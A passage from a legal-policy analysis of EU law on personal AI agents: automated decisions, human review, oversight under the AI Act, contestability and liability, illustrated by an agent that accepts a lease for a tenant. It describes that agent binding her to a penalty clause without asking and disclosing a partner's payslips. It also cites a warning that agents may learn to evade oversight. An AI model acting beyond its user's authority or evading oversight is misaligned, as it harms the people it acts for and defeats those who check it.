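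On the other hand, a person who is "subject to" a decision is normally in someone else's power. The landlord's system served the landlord, while Ana's agent was carrying out her request. If contract law treats the acceptance as Ana's, that is a weaker reason than it seems for data protection law not to treat it as the provider's decision about her. Contract law protects the landlord's reliance on the acceptance, while Article 22 concerns who had power over Ana.

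The Court of Justice has not ruled on the question. A sensible test would be who supplied the criteria. If Ana had set the district, the rent and a ban on exit penalties, an agent applying them would be carrying out her decision. But she said only "find and secure a flat", so the provider's model supplied nearly all the criteria. If the provider also ranked flats by commission, it was choosing for its own purposes, and the case for applying Article 22 would be strong.

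Even then, the article would give her little. The provider would argue that Ana ordered a service that makes such decisions, and would probably succeed under the contract exception. Ana could then demand that one of the provider's employees review the choice, but the employee could not release her from the lease and would know less than she does about where she wants to live. Asking Ana before the agent accepted the lease would have helped. Article 22 was written for people facing an institution, and a rule requiring the agent to ask its user first suits delegation better.

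The position changes if Ana lets a room and her agent rejects applicants, because the applicants are subject to someone else's decision. If letting the room takes her outside the household exemption, she becomes a controller and owes them the safeguards of Article 22, even though she may not know how the agent chose. If she stays within the exemption, they can turn only to the provider, which will say it was just following her instructions.

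### Speaking to a person at all

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments, took up the idea of a right to human contact in April 2017. A report for the Assembly by the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch research body, had proposed a right to "meaningful human contact". The Assembly's Recommendation 2102 was narrower. Out of concern that machines might replace human company for people who depend on others, it called for elderly people and people with disabilities to be able to choose a human being over a robot in their care. The recommendation is not binding, and no Council of Europe treaty has since included such a right.

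In EU consumer protection law, the right to human intervention has a different purpose, which is to make sure that consumers understand what they are about to sign. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), which concerns financial services that consumers buy at a distance, for example online, added this right to the Consumer Rights Directive. The right applies when consumers deal with a trader through chatbots, automated financial advice or similar tools.

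According to the recitals, consumers must always be able to reach a person before entering a contract, free of charge and during the trader's business hours. Afterwards they can do so only in justified cases, such as when renewing a contract or in serious difficulty, and only if this does not unduly burden the trader. The rule appears not to cover mortgages, investments and insurance, because other EU laws already regulate the explanations that sellers of these products must give.

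The right to a human that Irish media reported in July 2026 came from the 2023 directive and covers only people buying financial products or services. Hosford and Burne's *You now have a new legal right to speak to a human* (2026) described this limit correctly. Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* made the right look new and much broader, reporting that "shoppers" would soon be able to speak to someone by telephone. The directive's recitals do not mention a telephone call. The Irish regulations that introduced the right transpose the directive, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026). The finance minister signed them on 30 June as Statutory Instrument 309 of 2026, according to Matheson's *Ireland's new distance financial services rules*. Ireland was late, since EU states should have had their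 laws ready by December 2025 and applied them from 19 June 2026.

Someone buying shoes or booking a flight has no right under EU law to insist on dealing with a human being. Inside Privacy's *Transparency and Disclosure Obligations for AI Chatbots in Consumer Interactions* reports that the Commission's review of consumer law identified this gap. Consumers do have a right to communicate effectively with traders. In a 2019 case against Amazon (C-649/17), the Court of Justice held that a trader need not offer a telephone line if customers can reach it quickly and efficiently by other means, such as online chat. Unless' *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, a blog post by a company that sells customer-service software, concludes that a good chatbot can meet this test. Legislators have since tightened the rule by requiring online traders, from May 2022, to state a telephone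 number and an email address, although an AI system can answer both.

The Commission's plans for the Digital Fairness Act go further. In a press release (APA-OTS, *SPÖ-Grossmann*, 2026), the Austrian MEP Elisabeth Grossmann welcomed a proposed right to a human contact person. Her example is a passenger who claims compensation for a cancelled flight and gets stuck in an endless exchange with a chatbot. This right might not help tenants much, even if the proposal becomes law. But according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposal keeps the existing derogation for immovable property. Under the present directive, that derogation lets member states set stricter rules, so a government could probably still give people looking for a flat more protection.

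### What human contact costs, and who pays

Most customer questions are simple, and PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes AI as handling routine service faster and more cheaply than a call centre. If every customer may insist on a person, the firm must pay people to wait for calls, and customers who were happy with the chatbot will share the cost through higher prices. Small firms would find this hardest. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, criticised the Digital Fairness Act for adding bureaucracy and asked for better enforcement of existing laws.

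Part of the saving, however, comes from people who give up. Grossmann argues that many passengers abandon valid claims because they cannot get past the chatbot. The company Unless makes a similar point, although it sells the technology. Many support teams measure their "deflection rate", the share of enquiries that never reach an employee. This rate rises both when the chatbot solves a problem and when the customer gives up in frustration, so a firm that looks only at the rate cannot tell whether it has become more efficient or has kept money it owes.

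According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm to consumers a year, including lost time. That figure covers far more than human contact, so it cannot show whether the right to human contact alone is worth its cost.

The rules can also limit the expense. The EU directive requires human contact only during business hours and, once the contract exists, only in justified cases. California sets a time limit instead. From January 2027, businesses there must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back. Such limits make the cost objection much weaker for refused refunds, disputed debts and rejected applications, though it remains persuasive for questions about opening hours.

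A person may have good reason to insist on a human being because an employee can have the authority to make an exception and can be held responsible for refusing one. This reason doesn't apply if the employee may only read out the chatbot's answer. Supporters sometimes add that people understand problems better than AI systems do. A listener told Wilson's radio station that the systems tend to fail once a case becomes complicated. That was a fair description of older chatbots, but it is a weaker reason for a lasting right because the systems keep improving.

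### Must a firm deal with a customer's agent?

Like Ana, the landlord might want to insist on a person. EU law gives him no general right to one, but he can usually refuse to negotiate with software because he is free to choose how he concludes contracts. In some countries, discrimination law limits this freedom. A blanket refusal could exclude the tenant who is losing his sight, so the landlord might have to accept the tenant's agent or offer him another practical way to apply.

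The landlord has less freedom when Ana exercises a legal right. If her agent writes to request human intervention under Article 22, the GDPR lets him check her identity where he has reasonable doubts, and he can ask for proof that the agent acts for her. He probably cannot ignore the request merely because software sent it. The article requires a human on the controller's side but does not require Ana to write the request herself.

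Agents could greatly increase the work of honouring such rights. Few rejected applicants write to a landlord today, because writing takes effort. An agent could demand to deal with a person after every refusal, with almost no effort from its user, and a landlord's staff might spend their days answering these demands. The GDPR allows a controller to refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests, or to charge a reasonable fee for them. But an applicant's single request about one refusal does not meet either condition, even if ten thousand other applicants send the same request.

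A firm could reasonably ask a customer to join a conversation that her agent arranged, at least when it needs to know what she wants. But it should not be able to demand this of everyone, because for someone who cannot speak on the telephone or does not know the language, the agent may be the only practical way to reach a person at the firm.

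## Human review: what makes it more than a signature

Human review means that a person with the power to change a particular act or decision examines it. A signature alone does not prove this happened, because the person signing may not have examined anything, or may have examined the case carefully but had no power to refuse it.

Human oversight is the broader arrangement by which people monitor a system and can intervene in it or stop it. The provider of Ana's agent may employ a team that watches error rates across thousands of users and could shut the service down within minutes. This team provides oversight, but nobody on it will look at her lease. An approval prompt is a request, and it leads to review only if the person who receives it examines the act before answering, which delegators with approval fatigue often don't do.

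### Before, during and after the act

| When a person looks | In Ana's search | What they can still prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the act | Someone reads the lease before the agent accepts it | All of the harm | Delay, and possibly the flat |
| During the task | Someone watches the agent and stops it after the acceptance | Later steps, such as the deposit | Constant attention |
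| After the task | Someone reads the agent's log that evening | A repetition, and effects that are still reversible | The lease and the disclosure stand |

Watching an agent while it works is the hardest of these to keep up. Baum and colleagues draw on Thomas Sheridan's work on automated machinery. He divides a supervisor's job into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. During monitoring, supervisors' attention drifts and unusual events start to look familiar. This supports Baum and colleagues' advice to set the rules beforehand and inspect the results afterwards.

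Reviewing every act beforehand would not catch everything either, because some harms arise only from several acts combined. Twenty applications may each contain a reasonable set of documents, yet together spread Ana's bank statements across the city. A reviewer who looks at the first five as a group could notice this in time to stop the other fifteen.

A reviewer can also confirm that every step is correct and still overlook whether the steps serve the person's purpose. Baum and colleagues distinguish the immediate reasons for an action from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and merge correctly but still fail to follow its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Someone checking Ana's agent step by step might confirm that the landlord exists, the flat is in the right city and the deposit is below the cap. None of these checks would reveal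 that a long lease is a bad idea for someone who may have to move for work next year.

### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

Article 14 of the AI Act begins with the provider. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provider builds the necessary measures into the system, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. They must suit the system's risks, its independence and the context of its use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

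1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Review needs the fourth ability, but the article does not generally require anyone to use it on each decision. A deployer could therefore arguably comply by having one person watch many cases and step in occasionally. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

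The wording on automation bias requires little, since a reviewer who knows about the bias may still defer to the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for concentrating on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. A housing clerk whose employer gives her twelve seconds for each applicant will rely on the ranking regardless of the instructions in the provider's manual.

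The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk within the meaning of the Act. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which lets a reviewer reconstruct what happened. But deployers remain free to organise their own resources, and Article 26 sets no minimum time per case, so support could range from an experienced colleague and half an hour for the review to just a telephone number.

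Agents make both articles harder to apply. Nannini and colleagues warn that an agent may learn in training to evade oversight. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The technical standard meant to turn Article 14 into specifications was still a working draft in early 2026, with completion planned for the end of the year.

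### Why many personal agents fall outside both articles

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the duties for high-risk systems apply only to agents that are high-risk. Ana's agent does not appear to be high-risk, and she is not a deployer, so nobody has to build Article 14's measures into it or appoint a reviewer for it.

A provider could still come under Article 14 because of how it advertises. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's class depends largely on how the provider describes its intended purpose. If the provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising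 suggests the opposite. A firm that sells one agent for finding flats, sorting job applicants and assessing borrowers might therefore have to design the whole agent for human oversight, including the copy Ana uses. She would then have a better stop button, but still no trained reviewer. The guidelines are a draft, and the final version will not bind the courts.

A provider usually cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding human involvement. Freshfields, a law firm, says the draft treats human involvement as a duty for systems already in that class. Human involvement may, however, support an argument that a system does only limited or preparatory work and so qualifies for an exemption. Splitting an agent into modules does not avoid the high-risk class if the modules serve a combined purpose, because they are then assessed together under the draft.

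*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) attributes many of the Act's difficulties with agents to the fact that legislators adopted it before agents were in wide use. This particular gap also spares tenants the compliance duties of a company. The confirmation settings in the Digital Fairness Act proposal suit Ana's situation better, but they only give her the opportunity to review.

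### The Council of Europe's texts and the rules for platform workers

Article 8 of the Framework Convention obliges each state to have adequate transparency and oversight requirements, adapted to the context and the risks, for activities within the lifecycle of AI systems. The explanatory report lists human oversight as one possible mechanism, along with audits, certification and supervisory authorities, but the article itself does not mention human beings. A government could therefore comply through a well-staffed regulator without giving anyone the right to have a person review a particular act by an AI system.

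The draft guidelines on language models from the Convention 108 committee are more specific. According to PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026), the person who reviews a significant or irreversible act must have genuine authority to pause, override or reverse it. The power to reverse helps only if the act can be undone, so it would not have helped with the payslips once the landlord had read them.

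Under the draft, controllers should also keep records that let someone reconstruct a sequence of actions. Reviewers need these because they cannot rely on the agent's own written reasoning. The draft interprets data protection law, so it applies well to the disclosure of the payslips, but an exit penalty in a lease is mainly a matter for contract law.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives firmer rights to people who work through digital labour platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years and to involve workers' representatives. The staff who carry out the evaluation need competence, training and the authority to override those decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority.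 A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

Article 11 lets workers obtain an explanation of a decision that an automated system took or supported, and ask the platform to review it. The platform must answer a request for review in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. A courier in a state that missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law is in a weaker position, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. But national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the courier may have a claim for damages against the state.

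The directive does not help tenants, but it protects reviewers in a way that the AI Act does not. Article 26 of the Act requires overseers to have authority but does not expressly protect those who use it more often than their employer would like.

### Do overseers correct the system?

In 2022 the American scholar Ben Green published *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. He wanted public bodies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt a system, and to submit their evidence for public approval. The AI Act, adopted two years later, meets part of his criticism by requiring competence, authority and awareness of automation bias, but it does not expressly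 require deployers to show that their overseers catch errors.

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, had meanwhile tested this. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a 2023 experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. The team first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. It used the results to train AI models to predict how well a person would do. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and the "fair" ones did not.

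Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to, with real money depending on the choice. One group decided alone, one had advice from a fair model, and one from a generic model. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. Those who used the fair model showed no gender bias but still favoured Germans. Those who used the discriminatory model, a generic one that strongly favoured men, discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices to the same extent in all three groups.

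Participants often ignored the model's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following either model would have earned most of them more. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The advice still reversed the direction of the gender bias.

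In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer instructions on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had been right. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent the profession, but their answers suggest that warning people about bias does little if their organisation gives them no reason to act on the warning.

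In the experiment, nothing happened until the participant chose, whereas a person supervising an agent must often intervene to prevent an action. This difference probably makes people rely more on the system, since the agent continues if they do nothing.

In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, people mirrored the bias of the AI that advised them. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes the four qualified candidates as having equal credentials. Following the AI therefore had no obvious downside, which may have made people more compliant than the German and Italian professionals.

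Human oversight sometimes works. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine opinion piece by researchers, mentions child welfare experts in the United Kingdom who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. But in the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even over several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

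Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), in which an operator who rarely does the work loses the skill and knowledge of the situation that an emergency requires. In research they cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes when they retrain a system, tired reviewers could train it to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make later reviewers less careful.

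Their position paper reviews other research and reports no experiment of its own. Much of the evidence concerns chatbots or older kinds of automation, and the brain measurements they cite come from people writing essays. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as people did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent asks for permission to act. That difference is real, but it does not show how quickly reviewers of agents lose their skill, or whether breaks and practice would preserve it. Nobody seems to have measured this over a long period.

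The programmers trusted the system too much, and many of the professionals in Germany and Italy ignored good advice. Both groups had trouble telling good output from bad, and a reviewer's overall approval rate cannot show this problem.

### A thousand actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. A reviewer looks at each for 30 seconds and stops 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. The reviewer stops 8 harmful actions and misses 2, but also stops about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 8 of the roughly 58 stops (14%) are justified.

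The reading takes eight hours and twenty minutes. If each halt takes another ten minutes to sort out, the halts add nearly ten hours. One action in a hundred is harmful, and about six halts in seven are unnecessary, each causing a delay that somebody may complain about. The harm from the two actions the reviewer wrongly lets through may not surface for months. The reviewer therefore learns from experience to halt fewer actions.

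The second row of the table shows what could happen if the reviewer speeds up to ten seconds per action and stops only 50% of the harmful actions and 1% of the others. In the third row, the reviewer looks only at 100 actions that are hard to undo, which include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. With five minutes for each action, the reviewer stops 90% of the harmful ones and, as before, 5% of the rest.

| Reviewer | Harms caught | Harms that pass | Harmless actions halted | Share of halts that are justified | Reading time |
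|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, all 1,000 actions | 8 | 2 | about 50 | 14% | 8 h 20 min |
| Hurried, all 1,000 actions | 5 | 5 | about 10 | 34% | 2 h 47 min |
| Careful, 100 selected actions | about 7 | about 3 | about 5 | 61% | 8 h 20 min |

The hurried reviewer lets 5 harms pass instead of 2, but a manager cannot see this increase. The manager might well prefer the hurried reviewer, who finishes in a third of the time and whose halts are more often justified.

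Selection also means that no one reviews the two harmful actions outside the selected hundred, so the third reviewer catches slightly fewer harms than the first. That is acceptable if those two actions are easy to undo, but not if the selection was wrong. The figures are invented, and the improvement from 80% to 90% with more time is an assumption.

A second reviewer would help less than it seems. If two people each caught 80% of the harms independently, they would catch 9.6 of the 10 on average. If either could stop an action alone, they would also halt almost 97 harmless ones. Their errors are unlikely to be independent if both read the same reassuring summary, or if each expects the other to be careful.

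### Does the reviewer merely absorb the blame?

The careful reviewer has approved the two harms that get through. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car built to absorb the impact of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had little control over. On this view, review protects the firm more than the people its agent affects. The firm chooses the pace and benefits from the speed, and when something goes wrong it can point to an employee who clicked "approve". A firm may even prefer a weak reviewer to none, since a weak one costs little and provides the same signature as a careful one.

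The objection is right about many existing arrangements, but it only counts against bad review. All ten harms would have occurred without the careful reviewer. The objection does show that a firm should not be able to rely on an approval unless the reviewer had a fair chance to refuse.

Baum and colleagues propose separating blame from answerability. The person who sets an agent to work must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had the opportunity to take precautions. They also distinguish failures by where they arise. The instructions may have been incomplete, the system may have translated them badly, the agent may have failed to follow them, or nobody may have inspected the results properly. A different person is responsible for each kind of failure, so the last person to click is not automatically responsible for all of them. Under this account, however,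 Ana must answer for a lease because her instructions were incomplete. This seems fair only if the provider gave her a practical way to set better ones.

Firms can also make the reviewer's task achievable, most obviously by choosing fewer review points. Safin and Balta describe two ways to place them. A checkpoint always stops the agent at a fixed step, however confident it is. With escalation, the agent decides when to stop and ask, for example because its information is contradictory. Escalation saves more time but fails when the agent does not recognise a problem, and agents that ask too often or too vaguely lose their users' trust. Acts that are hard to undo therefore need checkpoints, while escalation suits other situations that are hard to predict.

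Reviewers also need enough time and an incentive to check carefully. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They would end output targets that discourage scrutiny and exclude reviewers who benefit when the agent's work is approved. They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, so that it does not influence them. These measures cost money, though a firm may be able to afford them if it reviews fewer actions. People may also dislike systems that make them think harder.

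Reviewers are also under less pressure if the agent can pause one step without stopping the whole task. While the lease is awaiting approval, Ana's agent could keep arranging viewings and asking other landlords about their terms. This works only if the other steps don't depend on the paused one. If the agent gave notice on her old flat while the new lease was on hold, she could end up with neither. The agent also needs a safe default in case nobody answers before the landlord's deadline. It should let the offer lapse rather than treat silence as approval.

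Finally, firms can test the reviewers. A firm that sees reviewers stop 8 harms does not know whether there were 10 to catch or 30. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, much as airport software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. A reviewer who finds 16 of 20 planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 80%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Planting errors also gives reviewers more to find, which may help them stay alert. The firm must make sure that a planted error never takes effect, even if a reviewer approves it.

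Other signs are easier to collect, such as reading times that stay the same while the cases become more complex. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data for performance ratings. Reviewers who know they are being timed may also just leave the window open longer. Planted errors are harder to game and would meet Green's demand for evidence better than a training certificate.

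### Who should have read Ana's lease?

Human review should have taken place after the landlord's final text arrived and before the agent accepted it. Review when the agent shortlisted the flat might have come before anyone had seen the clause. Review at the deposit stage would have been too late because Ana was already bound, and the 1,200-euro payment would have looked harmless because it was below the 1,500-euro cap. The review also had to be a required checkpoint, because the agent accepted the penalty without asking and so evidently did not treat it as grounds for escalation.

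An employee of the provider might have seen hundreds of leases and could have spotted an unusual clause. But the employee would not know how likely Ana is to move, and would have a conflict of interest if the provider earned a commission on the deal. An adviser from a tenants' association would have the expertise without the conflict, but probably could not review the lease within the hour that a landlord in a tight market allows. A second AI model could provide a useful check by reading all thirty pages at once and flagging the penalty, but it could not decide for Ana whether the flat was worth the risk.

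Ana should therefore have been the reviewer, because the decision depended on her plans and she had the power to say no. Her partner should have reviewed the payslips. Ana is not an expert on leases, so if she had received thirty pages with an "accept" button, her review would also have been only a signature. She needed a short message giving the penalty in euros, when it stops applying, and how it compares with other leases the agent had read. The agent could also have asked her what would happen if she had to leave in six months, and offered to send the clause to an adviser.

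With the acceptance on hold until the evening, she could have asked the landlord to remove the clause or reduce the penalty. He might have refused and let the flat to someone else, and she would then have lost it by her own decision.

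## Contestability: how to challenge what an agent has done

Nobody read Ana's lease before her agent accepted it, so she can only try to correct the result. Contestability means that an affected person can, in practice, challenge an act or decision and have it corrected. That person may be the delegator or someone who had no part in the delegation, such as Ana's partner or someone else who wanted the flat.

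Explanation, transparency, complaint and compensation can all exist without contestability. If the landlord told Ana exactly why his system rejected her and then let the flat to someone else, she could not use the explanation to change the outcome. Transparency means people can learn how a system works in general, often before it has affected them. A complaint may go to a body with no duty to answer it. Compensation pays for a loss but usually does not undo the act that caused it.

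### Five steps

To contest an agent's act, a person must be able to:

1. learn that the act took place;
2. identify who is responsible for it;
3. obtain the record of what happened and the reasons for it;
4. reach someone with the power to change the outcome;
5. have the effect undone or, if that is impossible, made good.

If one step fails, the later ones are usually useless. The partner has good claims under data protection law but cannot pursue those claims because they do not know that a landlord has the payslips.

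| Step | Law that helps | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the act | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14; AI Act, Article 26(11), from December 2027 | People whose data nobody processed need not hear anything |
| Identify who is responsible | GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | A private delegator is usually neither controller nor deployer |
| Obtain the record and reasons | GDPR, Article 15; AI Act, Article 86 | The right to reasons covers only some automated decisions and high-risk systems |
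| Reach someone with power | GDPR, Articles 22 and 77; Digital Services Act, Article 20; AI Act, Article 85 | Data protection authorities cannot cancel a lease, and AI Act authorities need not decide an individual's case |
| Undo the effect or make it good | National contract law; GDPR, Article 82; Product Liability Directive | Third parties rarely recover purely financial losses |

Most of these rights require a controller or deployer to complain against. When a private person's agent harms a stranger, the stranger can usually complain only against the provider.

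Article 14 of the Framework Convention covers several of the same steps. According to the text in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), states must ensure that AI systems that can significantly affect human rights are documented, and that affected people receive the information where appropriate. The information must be sufficient for them to contest decisions that the system made or "substantially informed" and, where relevant, the use of the system itself. Ana could then argue both that the landlord scored her wrongly and that he should not score tenants at all. States must also give people an effective way to complain. Article 15(1) adds procedural guarantees, and the drafters give human review before or after the decision as an example.

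The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) leaves each state to decide which effects are significant and when a system has substantially informed a decision. Article 14 of the treaty also requires remedies only for violations of human rights, and only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already require them. An exit penalty in a private lease would be very unlikely to qualify. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the treaty is to be implemented in the EU only through EU law, so people there will depend on that law even once the treaty is in force.

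### Records and reasons

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out whether a company holds their data and how it has used it. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that a controller must normally name the actual recipients of someone's data, not just the type of recipient. Later that year, in a case about a Finnish bank, the Court held that a customer could find out when and why staff had looked at his data. Ana's partner could therefore ask the provider when its agent opened the payslips and which landlord received them.

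The right to reasons is in Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency gave her suggested her credit standing was very good, and the agency explained only that it had given certain data about her equal weight. In October 2019 an Austrian court found this was not enough. The agency provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act because it thought the agency had complied.

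The customer went back to court, and the case reached the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that the main purpose of the right to reasons is to let people express their views on an automated decision and contest it. The controller must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

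Such an answer would be more useful to Ana than a list of weightings. If the landlord told her that she would have passed with another year in her job, she could check whether he had the right starting date. But several changes might each have reversed the result, and he could disclose only the least embarrassing one. For example, he might mention her time in the job and leave out that a different postcode would also have been enough. The duty to describe the principles actually applied should prevent this, but Ana could not tell whether he had complied.

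The Court of Justice also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret. A controller that considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This review also gives someone outside the company a chance to notice a misleading explanation.

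More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the EU Court of Justice's judgment, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna. The judgment may shorten the wait for later claimants, but a tenant needs an answer within days.

The judgment concerns solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, including scores on which someone else relies heavily. If an employee really decides, Ana may have no right to this explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a person was involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives a right to that explanation.

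It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 in December 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it has applied since August. But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so the landlord could argue that his system is not legally high-risk before December 2027. He could also rely on the exemption for older systems whose design does not change. His position seems stronger, and if it is right, Ana would have to rely on the GDPR.

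### Someone who can change the outcome

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether AI systems comply with the Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, concludes that complainants do not appear to need a personal stake. On that reading, the partner, a rival applicant or a tenants' association could all complain.

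But under the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the authority only has to take complaints into account in its market surveillance. It might order the provider to change the agent, which would help later users but would not release Ana from her lease. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* calls individual complaints an "essential contribution" to enforcement, so they mainly serve to inform the authorities. According to *Recital 170*, the legislators went no further because EU and national law already provide effective remedies, but people harmed by somebody else's agent often don't have one.

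Under Article 77 of the GDPR, an individual can complain to a data protection authority, which must investigate and report back. The complainant can go to court if the authority does not deal with the complaint or gives no update within three months. The authority can order a controller to erase data or stop using them. It could therefore order the landlord to delete the partner's payslips, although he would already know the salary.

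The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, covers disputes with platforms. Suppose a property portal removes Ana's tenant profile because text her agent wrote breaks its rules. The portal must give reasons and, unless it is a small company, accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, so software alone may not decide them. Ana could then turn to a certified dispute body, although its decision would not bind the portal. These rules concern the information users provide, so the portal could argue that they do not apply if it blocked her because the agent clicked too fast. They do not cover her dispute with the landlord, since the portal did not make the landlord's decision.

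### Who pays for the harm

Some effects of an agent's actions cannot be undone, and the person can then only seek compensation. Nannini and colleagues include the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that providers of agents must consider. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the version of the agent that Ana has already used. A substantial update after that date can count as a new product.

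The directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs on the provider's servers. Injured people must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

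A third party can claim under this law without being anyone's customer, regardless of whether Ana is a deployer or a controller. The company that built the underlying model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. The directive therefore makes it much easier to find someone responsible. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to its recitals, financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim.

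| Loss | New Product Liability Directive | Other possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's 1,200-euro deposit | No | Against the landlord or provider, under contract law |
| The disclosure of the partner's payslips | No | Against the provider, under Article 82 of the GDPR |
| A rival's lost chance of the flat | No | Against the landlord, if he discriminated |
| Family photographs that a faulty agent deletes while tidying a mailbox | Yes, unless recovery is free | Against the provider, under contract law |
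| Water damage after a faulty agent turns off the heating in winter | Yes | Against the provider, under national law |

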